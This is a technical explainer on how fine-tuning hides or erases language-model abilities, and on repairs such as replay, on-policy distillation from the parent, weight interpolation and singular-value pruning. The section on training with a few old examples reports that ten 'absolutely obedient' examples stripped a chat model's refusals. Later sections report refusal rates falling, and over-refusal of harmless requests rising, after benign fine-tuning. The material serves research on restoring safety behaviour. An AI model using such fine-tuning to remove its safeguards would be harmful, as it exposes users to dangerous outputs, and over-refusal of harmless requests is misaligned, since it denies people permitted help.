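If the information behind an ability survives fine-tuning, the model should relearn the ability quickly. Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the fine-tuning, trained each on the full grammar again, and counted the training steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the output (the normal share is 50%). As a control, they trained the same network from random weights.

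When relearning began after the output had changed but before the representations decayed, the network relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than the control learned them. After the decay, it relearned only the top level faster than the control, and the others more slowly.

Slow relearning is not proof of erasure, however. The bottom-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even when their representations were intact. A new network picks them up in very few steps, while the fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. Relearning times at every level also began to rise before the representations decayed, because longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules ever less probable. (This experiment used a single random seed.)

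Luo and colleagues repeated the work with real languages. They pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost vanished from its output well before step 100. After step 100, the model's internal states for French sentences grew more similar to those for the same sentences with their words shuffled, a sign that it was losing the structure of the language.

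They then trained several checkpoints on bilingual text again. The checkpoint from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards took nearly as long to recover it as a model that had only ever seen English took to learn it. The overall pattern was similar when they removed English instead, and when they used Turkish in place of French.

At 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step, the model had trained on about 3.3 million tokens by step 100 and about 33 million by step 1,000. Many single-task corpora are that size, so erasure can happen in ordinary runs. But this model was very small, and the timing could be different in a large one. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use only one style of code formatting, they saw similar timescales only in some cases.

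### Changing the prompt

A trainer can apply these findings in a series of tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. The first test is whether the loss of ability is larger than the noise between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times on the same Greek reasoning data, changing only the random seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

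If the loss is real, the trainer can try other prompts. Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that a model first infers which task a prompt calls for and then applies the matching ability, and that fine-tuning biases the inference towards the new task. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, after training on a series of tasks, had to say whether one sentence followed from another and answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a different task. A wrong answer that belongs to another task is a good reason to suspect a hidden ability.

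The trainer takes the questions that the parent answered correctly and the fine-tuned model got wrong, then asks them again in forms that look less like the fine-tuning data. For example, the questions can be reworded, preceded by a few worked examples, or translated into another language that the parent handles well. The parent should get the same variants, to check whether the new form is itself easier or harder.

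A model can get a fact right by luck, so it helps to test each fact with many prompts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses an earlier method that tests each fact with several random sets of worked examples in the prompt. A fact is highly known if the model answers correctly with every set, and unknown if it never does. Facts in between are classed as maybe known or weakly known. A fact that drops from highly known to weakly known has become harder for the model to recall, but it has not been completely erased.

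Prompts that contain hints are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues gave models the start of a correct explanation and let them finish it. Llama2-13B needed about 40% of the explanation to return steadily to its earlier accuracy on two inference tasks, and Qwen2-0.5B needed 80%. The researchers checked the explanations and found that only the first 20% was free of clues to the answer. With that much, the larger models recovered only partly.

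They then used a program to search for meaningless text to add to each question, and this brought back more than 90% of the lost answers. But the program searched separately for every question, and in some runs it searched for text that would produce the correct answer. A search that strong might also get right answers from a model that never learned the task. Running the same search on such a model would show how much of the recovery reflects real knowledge.

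If a model succeeds with an ordinary prompt that contains no hints, that is strong evidence that the ability was only hidden, but a failure is weak evidence that it was erased. For example, Luo and colleagues gave their model the first half of a sequence written partly with deleted rules and had it generate the rest. The model interpreted the first half correctly but almost always continued with kept rules.

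### Scoring answers without their format

Some apparent losses are only changes in answer format, as in the coding models' replies described earlier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found an apparent loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions in all 12 fine-tuned models they compared. When they asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

The trainer can also score only the replies that used the requested format. For the Qwen model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos released, this reduced the gap between the model and its parent from 9.6 points to 0.2 in maths, but only from 6.6 to 4.0 on commonsense questions. This method is less reliable than asking again, because the model may have kept to the format mainly on easier questions.

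A third option is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to a list of plausible answers, ignoring its written reply. In the first transformer that Palit and colleagues tested, recall of group A fell to 12%, but the right answer still ranked first within A's half for 86% of the facts. If a model seems to have forgotten capital cities, the trainer could compare the probabilities of 20 capitals, where guessing would be right 5% of the time.

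These scores can show that a model still has a piece of knowledge, but not that it can write the answer itself, because choosing from a list is easier. A model that picks the right proof out of four may be unable to write one. A poor score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, either. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a study of methods for deliberately removing knowledge, points out that a model can fail every multiple-choice question about some content while a decoder trained on its internal states can still write that content out.

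### Training a probe on internal states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) used probes after trying to make Llama 2 7B forget 21 tasks, each with two possible answers. They fine-tuned the model first on correct answers, then on answers chosen at random. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, on some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions about a passage, but stayed at 86% on easy science questions.

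To find out whether the lost skills were still in the model, they recorded its state in the fifth-to-last layer for pairs of questions and answers. They trained a probe to tell right pairs from wrong ones and tested it on new pairs. The probe did about as well as before the forgetting, even on tasks where the model's own answers were no better than chance.

The probe itself may learn some of the task from its labelled examples. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), after several methods had made an image classifier stop recognising one class of image, probes could still identify 70 to 83% of those images. But a probe on a network that had never been trained on that class also identified 45% of them, so only the accuracy above 45% is evidence that something survived.

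A trainer should therefore run the same probe on the parent, on the fine-tuned model, and on a control without the ability. The easiest control is a network of the same architecture with random weights, but it is a weak one because any pretrained model has features that help with many tasks. Luo and colleagues found a better design for their grammar. They trained the probe only on sequences with kept rules and tested it on sequences with deleted ones, so it could not have learned the deleted rules from its own training. Similarly, one could train a probe to detect sentiment in English reviews and test it on French ones.

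Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present at some layer. The model may still be unable to use it, because the probe has its own trained readout and the model's later layers may no longer pass the information on. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, since it could be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Timing relearning

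Relearning takes the most work, but it comes closest to answering the practical question of how much training a repair would need. The trainer copies the fine-tuned model, trains the copy on the old material, and records how many steps the copy needs to reach the parent's score. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier studies that used this recovery time to judge how thoroughly a network had lost a concept.

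The result depends heavily on the control. In the bilingual experiment, the English-only model learned French faster than a network with random weights because the two languages share structure. Compared with random weights, almost any pretrained model would seem to have retained French. The right control is a model that lacks only the ability in question, but few trainers can afford to pretrain one.

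For facts, the trainer can use a substitute that takes less compute, which is to teach the same fine-tuned model two matched sets, one of facts that the parent knew and one of invented facts in the same style. If the model learns the old facts in 20 steps and the invented ones in 200, it had probably kept most of the old information. If both sets take 200 steps, the model had probably lost that information or strongly suppressed it.

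It is an even clearer sign of a hidden ability if the model recovers facts that the relearning data leave out. The trainer can split the forgotten facts in half, train on one half and test on the other. If recall of the tested half rises, the model can't have learned those answers from the relearning data. Palit and colleagues saw something similar when they replayed 16 of 128 old facts while fine-tuning their simplified model. When recall was at its lowest, the model recalled 50% of the other 112 facts, compared with 17% without replay. By the end, the gap had narrowed to 62% against 54%, so replay had mostly prevented hiding and done little against erosion. The split is less useful for skills, because a model can learn a skill anew from half of the examples and apply it to the rest.

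### Choosing a repair from the results

No single test can prove that an ability is erased, but failures on several tests make erasure likely. The trainer should test each ability that seems lost separately, since fine-tuning may hide one ability and erase another in the same model.

| Result | Likely explanation | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers return with another prompt or scoring method | Hidden | A new prompt or output format |
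| Prompts fail, but the probe beats its control and relearning is fast | Hidden, with the output suppressed | Brief training on old examples |
| The probe beats its control, but relearning is slow | Strong suppression, or information the model can't use | Longer training on old examples |
| Neither the probe nor relearning beats its control | Probably erased | Teaching the ability again in full, or returning to the parent's weights |

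## Restoring lost abilities by further training

If an ability is only hidden, brief training on a few old examples may bring it back. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) restored a chat model's refusals with ten such examples.

### Training on a few old examples

Llama-2-7B-Chat at first refused every request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. After ten passes of training on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none of the requests. To repair the model, Zheng and colleagues had the original version write refusals to ten harmful requests, then trained the damaged version on those for ten passes. It then refused about 99% of the AdvBench requests.

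Ten examples are too few to teach a model what counts as harmful, so the model had probably kept much of that knowledge. But a model that refuses everything would also do well on AdvBench, so anyone who copies this repair should test the model on harmless requests too. The repair also undid what the previous ten examples had taught, and therefore doesn't show that a new skill can survive a repair.

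A second experiment tested knowledge. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then trained each checkpoint for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the early checkpoints and to 96% for the last one, so the model had kept nearly all of the tested answers. Half of the old questions is a lot of data, and the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough.

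Replaying 20% of the old data during the training on new people left accuracy on the old questions at 77%. Freezing the layers nearest the input, which needs no old data, raised that accuracy from 11% to 44%. Freezing has a drawback when the new task requires new knowledge. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on corrected facts, freezing one layer after the first batch helped, but freezing three did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

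In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured how many steps it takes to restore a lost ability by further training, which they called reverse fine-tuning. They trained small transformers to count letters in a string, fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps to count only the letter *b*, and then trained them to count the letter *a* again. Models whose pretraining had often included counting *b* needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Models whose pretraining had rarely included it needed about 3,000, and a control that had learned to count only *b* needed 4,500.

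When every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, the models that had rarely counted b could learn to count the a's and add one instead of counting the b's. These models were still using their old ability to count a's, and after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring back the original count.

Jain and colleagues also trained small models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. They then trained these models to include twists again, alongside a control that had never trained on stories with twists. Before this further training, two of the six fine-tuned models included twists in 12% of their stories, the same as the control. After 30 steps, these two included twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, compared with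 44%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories, but all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control at both points.

A trainer could therefore try 10, 100 and 1,000 old examples, starting each time from a fresh copy of the fine-tuned model, and stop when the old ability returns. Adding some target-task examples should help protect the new skill. This method works best for a narrow behaviour such as refusing, because a few examples may not cover an ability that takes many forms, such as following instructions.

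### Teaching a chat model a company's documents

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes how to restore a model's general ability to follow instructions. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and started from the chat model Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (parent) | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
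| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation from the parent | 41% | 83% |

The parent had never seen the documents, so its 18% came from guessing.

The researchers had no access to Qwen3's pretraining data, so they needed a substitute for replaying it. They took the prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction data, and had Qwen3-8B write new answers, because training on a model's own answers reinforces what it already does. Answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, preserved chat abilities less well.

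The model learned more about the company when the mixture contained more documents. Mixtures with at least 30% chat data preserved most of its instruction following, but even 100% chat data did not preserve the original IFEval score. With every mixture, the score fell during training, then levelled off and recovered slightly as the learning rate declined. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some instruction following.

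Training a model on its own answers can make it worse. The researchers confirmed this with Qwen3-32B, whose IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate they tried. The gradients from a model's own samples cancel only on average, as the earlier example with "yes" and "no" showed, so each batch still moves the model a little. The stored answers are then no longer samples from the current model, and the errors can build up. A KL loss against the frozen parent would avoid this sampling noise, but the researchers did not try one in the mixture.

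### Distilling the parent back into the model

They recovered most of the remaining loss with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Here the student is the fine-tuned model and the teacher is its own parent. The procedure is:

1. Freeze a copy of the parent and collect general prompts that call for the lost ability. Thinking Machines Lab used the Tulu 3 prompts again.
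2. Have the student answer a batch of prompts, and record the log-probability it gave to each token it wrote. The researchers used 64 prompts per batch and four answers to each.
3. Run the parent over the same answers to get the log-probability it would have given to each of those tokens. The parent writes nothing, so this takes a single pass.
4. Give each token a reward and update the student by policy gradient, with the reward as the advantage.
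5. Repeat with new answers from the updated student.

The reward is the negative of the difference between the student's log-probability and the parent's:

reward = −(log p_student − log p_parent)

Suppose a user asks for a reply entirely in lower case. For the first word, the parent gives "the" a probability of 95% and "The" 5%. After training on documents, the student gives them 20% and 80%. If the student writes "The", the reward is ln 0.05 − ln 0.80, or −2.77. If it writes "the", the reward is ln 0.95 − ln 0.20, or 1.56. Either update makes the student more likely to write "the".

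Averaged over the student's choices, the reward is 0.8 × (−2.77) + 0.2 × 1.56, or −1.91. This is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the parent, so raising the average reward brings the two models' probabilities closer. Once the probabilities match, each reward is zero.

The method can be fast. In a separate maths experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into the original model in fewer than 10 steps. The method also works with incomplete answers, because the parent can score any part of them.

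Scoring only the token the student wrote gives a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this often makes training unstable, and instead compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token. But *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring one sampled token worked about as well as scoring up to 64 likely ones. The single-token version is simpler and probably good enough for a first attempt.

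In the document experiment, distillation raised IFEval from 79% to 83%, recovering four of the six points that the mixed model had lost. Replay had prevented a much larger loss, since training on documents alone had lowered the score by 40 points. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so each score has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points and the four-point gain is uncertain.

Knowledge of the documents rose from 36% to 41%, although the Tulu 3 prompts were unrelated to the company and the parent model had no information about it. If this gain is real, the model already contained those facts and became better at stating them in its answers.

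### How much distillation can recover

Thinking Machines Lab repaired the model trained on the mixture but not the one trained on documents alone, so the experiment doesn't show that distillation can restore a model whose score has fallen to 45%.

In the self-distillation study described earlier, where the losses were larger, the repair stage after SFT recovered 81% of the general performance lost in training on tool use, 56% for chemistry and 45% for medicine. Performance on the target tasks barely changed.

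The other experiment, described in *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026), followed much heavier training. To build a product-search model for the shopping site Taobao, the developers trained Qwen3-0.6B on about 800 million shopping examples with a little general chat mixed in. They then distilled the original Qwen model into the shopping model using two million examples.

| Test | Original model | After shopping training | After repair |
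|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 55.2 | 16.2 | 32.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 54.5 | 39.4 | 47.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 44.6 | 39.2 | 38.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 42.6 | 35.8 | 36.9 |
| INCLUDE (knowledge in many languages) | 34.4 | 29.5 | 29.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The repair recovered 42% of the loss in maths and about half of the loss in instruction following, but almost none of the loss in knowledge. This may be because the shopping training suppressed some skills but erased some facts. The developers also averaged the repaired weights equally with the pre-repair weights, which may have weakened the repair's effect. The original model's scores come from Qwen's own report, so small differences may reflect the testing method.

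### Choosing the teacher and the prompts

On-policy distillation requires the parent's token probabilities. A trainer should therefore keep the parent's weights, and someone who fine-tunes through a commercial service should check whether it provides these probabilities.

Using a stronger model as the teacher in place of the parent can harm the student. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at maths, and trained it on maths problems by distillation from a seven-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher. The student got worse, falling to about the same level as when its teacher was its own checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning.

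A second danger is that repair can undo the gains from reinforcement learning. The run with the earlier checkpoint as teacher lost all of them. If the repair prompts cover the target task, the student learns to do that task as badly as the earlier checkpoint did, so the trainer should keep such prompts out of the repair set.

The prompts must also make the student use the missing ability. To restore French replies, for example, the student has to answer French prompts. The prompts' wording matters too. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, students learned more when maths problems came with the same instructions used in the teacher's training. Using only prompts from the teacher's training made the student's output less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in others.

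As with GRPO, the student must produce the missing behaviour occasionally. The nutrition models replied in the user's language 1.9% of the time, so a batch of 256 answers would contain about five such replies for the parent to reward. If the behaviour is much rarer, the trainer could begin with brief SFT on the parent's answers. Li and colleagues found that a similar but larger first stage, using 200,000 answers, made distillation from an unfamiliar teacher work much better.

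Long answers make the parent's scores less reliable. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over from students partway through maths solutions. The teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable late in the run when the limit was 10,000 or more.

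### Keeping the new skill during the repair

Further training can weaken the new skill even when the prompts don't cover it. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model logic, maths, programming, safety and instruction following, one after another, by distilling from an expert model in each. Its average score on 14 tests was 6.2 points lower than that of a model that had learned all five together.

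Qiu then added a short repair of 35 steps, using the checkpoint saved after each subject as the teacher for that subject. This recovered 5.9 points. The same repair lowered the score on the newest subject after five of the six training methods it was tested with.

Replay during training did about as well as the repair. At each stage, the model also answered prompts from earlier subjects, with its own previous version as the teacher. This recovered 5.8 points and needed one saved model at a time instead of five. But it too lowered the score on the newest subject compared with lighter replay, and the number of replay steps grew with the square of the number of stages.

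One remedy is to use two teachers. The parent scores answers to general prompts, and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model scores answers to target-task prompts. Qiu describes an earlier method, CaMOPD, that does this with three general steps for every target-task step. *Pailitao-MMSearch* describes a simpler safeguard, continuing the ordinary shopping training during the repair. With any method, each repair checkpoint needs the same tests of old and new abilities as the original run.

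### Combining single-task specialists

Several AI companies train a separate specialist model for each kind of task and then distill the specialists into one model, to avoid the forgetting that sequential training causes. A specialist can lose other abilities as long as it is a good teacher in its own field.

For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developers trained specialist models in six fields, including maths, programming and web search, all from the same base model. They then used the specialist models to generate training data for the final model. They report that models trained on these data performed "only marginally below" the specialist models, and that later reinforcement learning closed the gap.

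Most of the newer systems have the student write the answers. *DeepSeek-V4* combines more than ten teachers this way, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve, and *Motif 3* (2026) seven. *GLM-5* (2026) instead trains one model in several stages and uses distillation as a last step to restore lost abilities, with checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, measured what is lost when separate skills are combined in one model. They trained specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering from one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and compared several ways to get all three skills into a single model. IFBench is a harder test of instruction following, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

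| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Share of specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on all three together | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on each in turn | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 78% |
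| SFT on the specialists' answers | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 82% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 94% |

The last column averages the three fields. In software engineering, the specialist gained 15.4 points and the distilled model gained 14.6, or 95% as much. The distilled model fell furthest behind the specialist on AIME 2025, by 3.3 points, but beat it on AIME 2026.

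Ma and colleagues also report results for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi. After distillation, it scored slightly higher than its teachers on five of seven tests and lower on the other two, by 2.2 points on IFBench and 0.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

Combining specialists is harder when they have moved far from the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that the strongest earlier method recovered 79.8% of the average gain of six such specialists, which worked with both images and text. The paper's new method recovered 97.0%. It starts from the specialists' merged weights and concentrates on questions that the specialists can answer and the student can't.

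These figures cover only the specialists' own fields, so they don't show whether the combined model lost other abilities. Some developers guard against such losses by using the student's original version as one of the teachers, as in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *Branch and Consolidate*.

Someone with a single target task can use the same approach with only two teachers. The student starts as a copy of the parent, so it has all the old abilities and only one new skill to learn. The fine-tuned model teaches the target task, and the parent teaches everything else.

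Training the parent with rewards from the fine-tuned model should suit skills that the parent already shows sometimes, but not new facts. A parent that has never seen a company's documents would almost never answer questions about them correctly, so the fine-tuned model would have few right answers to reward. For facts, it makes more sense to start from the fine-tuned model, which already knows them, and use the parent to restore the abilities lost in fine-tuning.

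## Restoring lost abilities without retraining the model

Distillation from the parent requires training, and someone who has only downloaded a finished checkpoint may lack the prompts or computing time for it. But the parent is usually still available and has every ability the fine-tuned model lost, so a trainer can try to combine the two models without further training.

### Moving the weights part of the way back

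The simplest repair is a weighted average of the two models, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make fine-tuned image models more robust. For every weight,

w = w_parent + λ(w_tuned − w_parent)

Setting λ = 0 gives the parent model, and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. If a weight is 0.50 in the parent and 0.58 in the fine-tuned model, λ = 0.5 makes it 0.54. To choose λ, the trainer builds a copy at each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, runs the same tests of old and new abilities on each copy, and plots the scores as in the replay sweep. Only the testing takes significant time or compute.

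In the two-weight example from the first section, plain fine-tuning moved both weights from 0 to ½, so interpolation sets both to λ/2. The new-task loss is then ½(1 − λ)² and the old-task loss is λ².

| λ | New-task loss | Old-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parent) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 0 | 1 |

Going halfway back removes three quarters of the damage and gives up only a quarter of the improvement. But no λ brings both losses to zero, because the point where both are zero (a = 0, b = 1) is not on the line between the two models. In this example, training also followed that line, so an earlier checkpoint would have been just as good. Real training takes a less direct path, so interpolation may beat an earlier checkpoint, but it is worth comparing the interpolated model with any checkpoints that were saved.

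*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) tested the halfway point on language models. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks, one task per model. The table shows three of the Qwen models, with the target tasks in bold. The last column gives the scores after DG-Hard, a repair method explained below.

| Training | Test | Parent | λ = 0.5 | Fine-tuned | DG-Hard |
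|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | **MedQA** | 63.1 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| | GSM8K (school maths) | 93.0 | 85.9 | 1.1 | 81.6 |
| | MATH-500 (harder maths) | 53.2 | 59.2 | 26.4 | 60.0 |
| Resolving pronouns | **Winogrande** | 63.9 | 85.8 | 89.7 | 89.5 |
| | GSM8K | 93.0 | 91.7 | 57.1 | 88.0 |
| | ARC-Challenge (science) | 86.4 | 80.6 | 63.1 | 74.2 |
| | HellaSwag (common sense) | 50.6 | 60.3 | 87.3 | 85.3 |
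| Matching answers to questions | **WikiQA** | 49.7 | 96.3 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 86.4 | 80.7 | 89.9 | 78.7 |

The medical model had almost stopped solving school maths problems, yet halfway back to the parent it solved 86% of them and lost nothing on medicine. (This doesn't prove that the ability was only hidden, since interpolation brings back part of the parent's weights.)

Moving the pronoun model's weights halfway back to their original values reversed 97% of its loss in school maths and 75% of its loss in science, but also removed 15% of its gain on the target task. A λ near 0 would be best for maths questions and a λ near 1 for pronoun questions, but the model has to use a single set of weights for both.

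An average can even be worse than both of the models it combines. The WikiQA model scored 80.7% on science questions at the halfway point between its parent and the fine-tuned version, lower than either.

### Other ways of merging weights

Interpolation is a simple case of model merging, which combines the weights of two or more models. Results for merging are mixed. In their question-by-question study of forgetting, Harmon and colleagues concluded that merging "does not reliably mitigate forgetting". However, they cite a 2024 study, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, in which averaging reduced the forgetting caused by training on human preferences. Averaging also helped in *EVE*, described earlier.

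Some newer methods decide separately for each weight whether to keep its change. One, forgetting-aware pruning (FAPM), scores each change by its absolute size and its size relative to the parent's weight, then undoes 90% of the changes. In Abro and Tahir's tests, this restored 87% of the lost performance on average but also removed most of the gains from training. The WikiQA model fell to 49.9%, almost exactly the parent's score, and the medical model ended up slightly worse at medicine than its parent. Undoing a smaller percentage might have worked better, but the trainer would then have to tune that percentage too.

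### Removing the weak parts of the update

Interpolation shrinks every part of the weight change equally. DG-Hard, Abro and Tahir's method, tries to separate the useful part from the rest. They assume that fine-tuning makes a few strong, consistent changes that serve the task and many weak ones that resemble random noise. The weak changes come from training on small batches of examples, and they remain because removing them would not lower the loss. They may disturb other abilities.

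The repair treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the parent's matrix from the fine-tuned one to get the update.
2. Use singular value decomposition to split the update into directions, each with a strength.
3. Find the median strength and multiply it by a constant, which is 2.858 for a square matrix. This is the threshold.
4. Remove every direction below the threshold, then add what remains to the parent's matrix.

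If the median strength is 0.10, for example, everything below 0.286 goes.

The constant comes from random matrix theory. In a large n-by-n matrix of pure noise with standard deviation σ, no direction is stronger than about 2σ√n, so anything stronger must contain some signal. Directions just above that limit are still mostly noise. In 2014, Matan Gavish and David Donoho proved that the best cutoff is (4/√3)σ√n, or about 2.31σ√n, if the aim is to recover the signal with the smallest squared error. σ isn't known in advance, but if most directions are noise, it can be estimated from their median strength.

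DG-Hard kept only 30 of 3,072 directions in one matrix from a Llama model. Repairing a whole model took at most three minutes on one GPU and required no data.

Abro and Tahir tested each of their 14 fine-tuned models on nine abilities outside its task. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least three points and 55 had risen by at least three. DG-Hard restored 80.9% of the losses on average and interpolation at λ = 0.5 restored 76.3%, a difference within the margin of error. DG-Hard had a clearer advantage in preserving the unplanned gains, keeping 73.1% of them compared with 55.8% for interpolation. It also did slightly more new damage. Of the scores that fine-tuning had left roughly unchanged, 15% ended up at least three points below the parent's after DG-Hard and 10% after interpolation. On a score combining old and new abilities, DG-Hard scored highest for six of the seven Qwen models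 but only one of the seven Llama models, while interpolation scored highest for four of the Llama models.

It is unclear how much the unplanned gains matter. The Qwen parent scored only 34.6% on IFEval, and training it on yes-or-no questions raised the score to 74.4%. Such training can't have taught the model much about following instructions, so the parent's low score was probably due to something other than an inability to follow them, such as the form of its answers.

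The reported 97.3% retention of the target skill also overstates how much of the improvement from fine-tuning survives, because it compares the repaired model's score with the fine-tuned model's score without accounting for the parent model's score. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's score from 71.8% to 77.0%. DG-Hard then lowered it to 75.1%, which is 97.5% of the fine-tuned score but only 64% of the gain.

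Palit and colleagues had earlier restored forgotten facts by removing the strongest direction of each update. This is hard to reconcile with the theory behind DG-Hard, which is designed to keep that direction. Shuttleworth and colleagues likewise reduced forgetting by weakening a strong direction that LoRA had added. Perhaps both strong and weak directions cause damage, in proportions that depend on the task. Both edits are fast enough to try on the same checkpoint.

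DG-Hard is also unsuitable for LoRA. A rank-16 update has only 16 directions with nonzero strength, so the median strength is zero and the method removes nothing.

### Effects on refusals

Abro and Tahir also ran safety tests on six of their models, adding to the limited evidence on how harmless training data affects safety. Training on pronoun questions lowered the share of harmful HarmBench requests that the Qwen model refused from 96% to 81%, and DG-Hard raised it to 94.5%. The Llama model's refusal rate fell from 88% to 75.5%, and DG-Hard raised it to 84%. Llama's answers also scored higher for harmfulness on a separate test after the training, and DG-Hard reversed only about half of that increase.

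The WikiQA data had the opposite effect on Qwen. The model refused every harmful request, but it also refused or only partly answered 15.6% of harmless ones, up from 2.8%. DG-Hard reduced this to 4.0%. The repair did not always help. It lowered the medical Qwen model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 99.5% to 91.5%, below the parent's 95%.

### A side network for general prompts

A repair that changes the weights affects every prompt. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and add a small side network that can switch itself off. It reads the model's internal states at six layers and computes a correction to the final state, from which the model derives its next-token probabilities:

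repaired state = original state + g × correction

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that the side network calculates from the prompt. It should be close to 1 for a general question and close to 0 for a question from the target task, where the fine-tuned model should answer as before. Values below 0.1 count as zero. The side network has about ten million parameters, roughly 0.13% of the main model's.

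HyperRepair uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the weights of a side network, which would normally have to be trained separately for each damaged model. The trainer runs the parent and the fine-tuned model on 150 general prompts, without answers, and records the average change in each layer's internal state. From the direction and size of these changes, the hypernetwork produces a complete side network, including its gate. The whole process takes less than a minute on one GPU and uses no examples from the target task.

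However, this method requires a lot of training first. The researchers prepared a hypernetwork for each of two parent models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using nine of the LoRA models they had fine-tuned from that parent on other tasks. They trained a side network for each of the nine for 1,500 steps, using labelled general examples and unlabelled prompts from that model's task. They then trained the hypernetwork for 3,000 steps to reproduce those side networks and their effects. Repairing models with a different parent requires repeating the whole process.

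In the main test, HyperRepair repaired models that were each fine-tuned for one of three tasks not used to train it: classifying contract clauses, recognising commands to a voice assistant, and answering questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage. The repaired models averaged 93.4% of their parent models' score on 15 general tests and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on the target tasks.

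On average across the published scores, the damaged models already had about 82% of their parents' general score before the repair. The repair closed about 62% of the remaining gap overall, with 78% for Qwen and 50% for Llama.

Some of that improvement is probably new learning. The side networks trained mostly on examples from the same data sets as the tests, and one repaired Qwen model scored 70.4% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 51.4% for its parent. The Llama models recovered little of their broad knowledge. Their MMLU score had fallen from 64.0% to an average of 28.3%, close to what guessing would score, and the repair raised it only to 31.7%.

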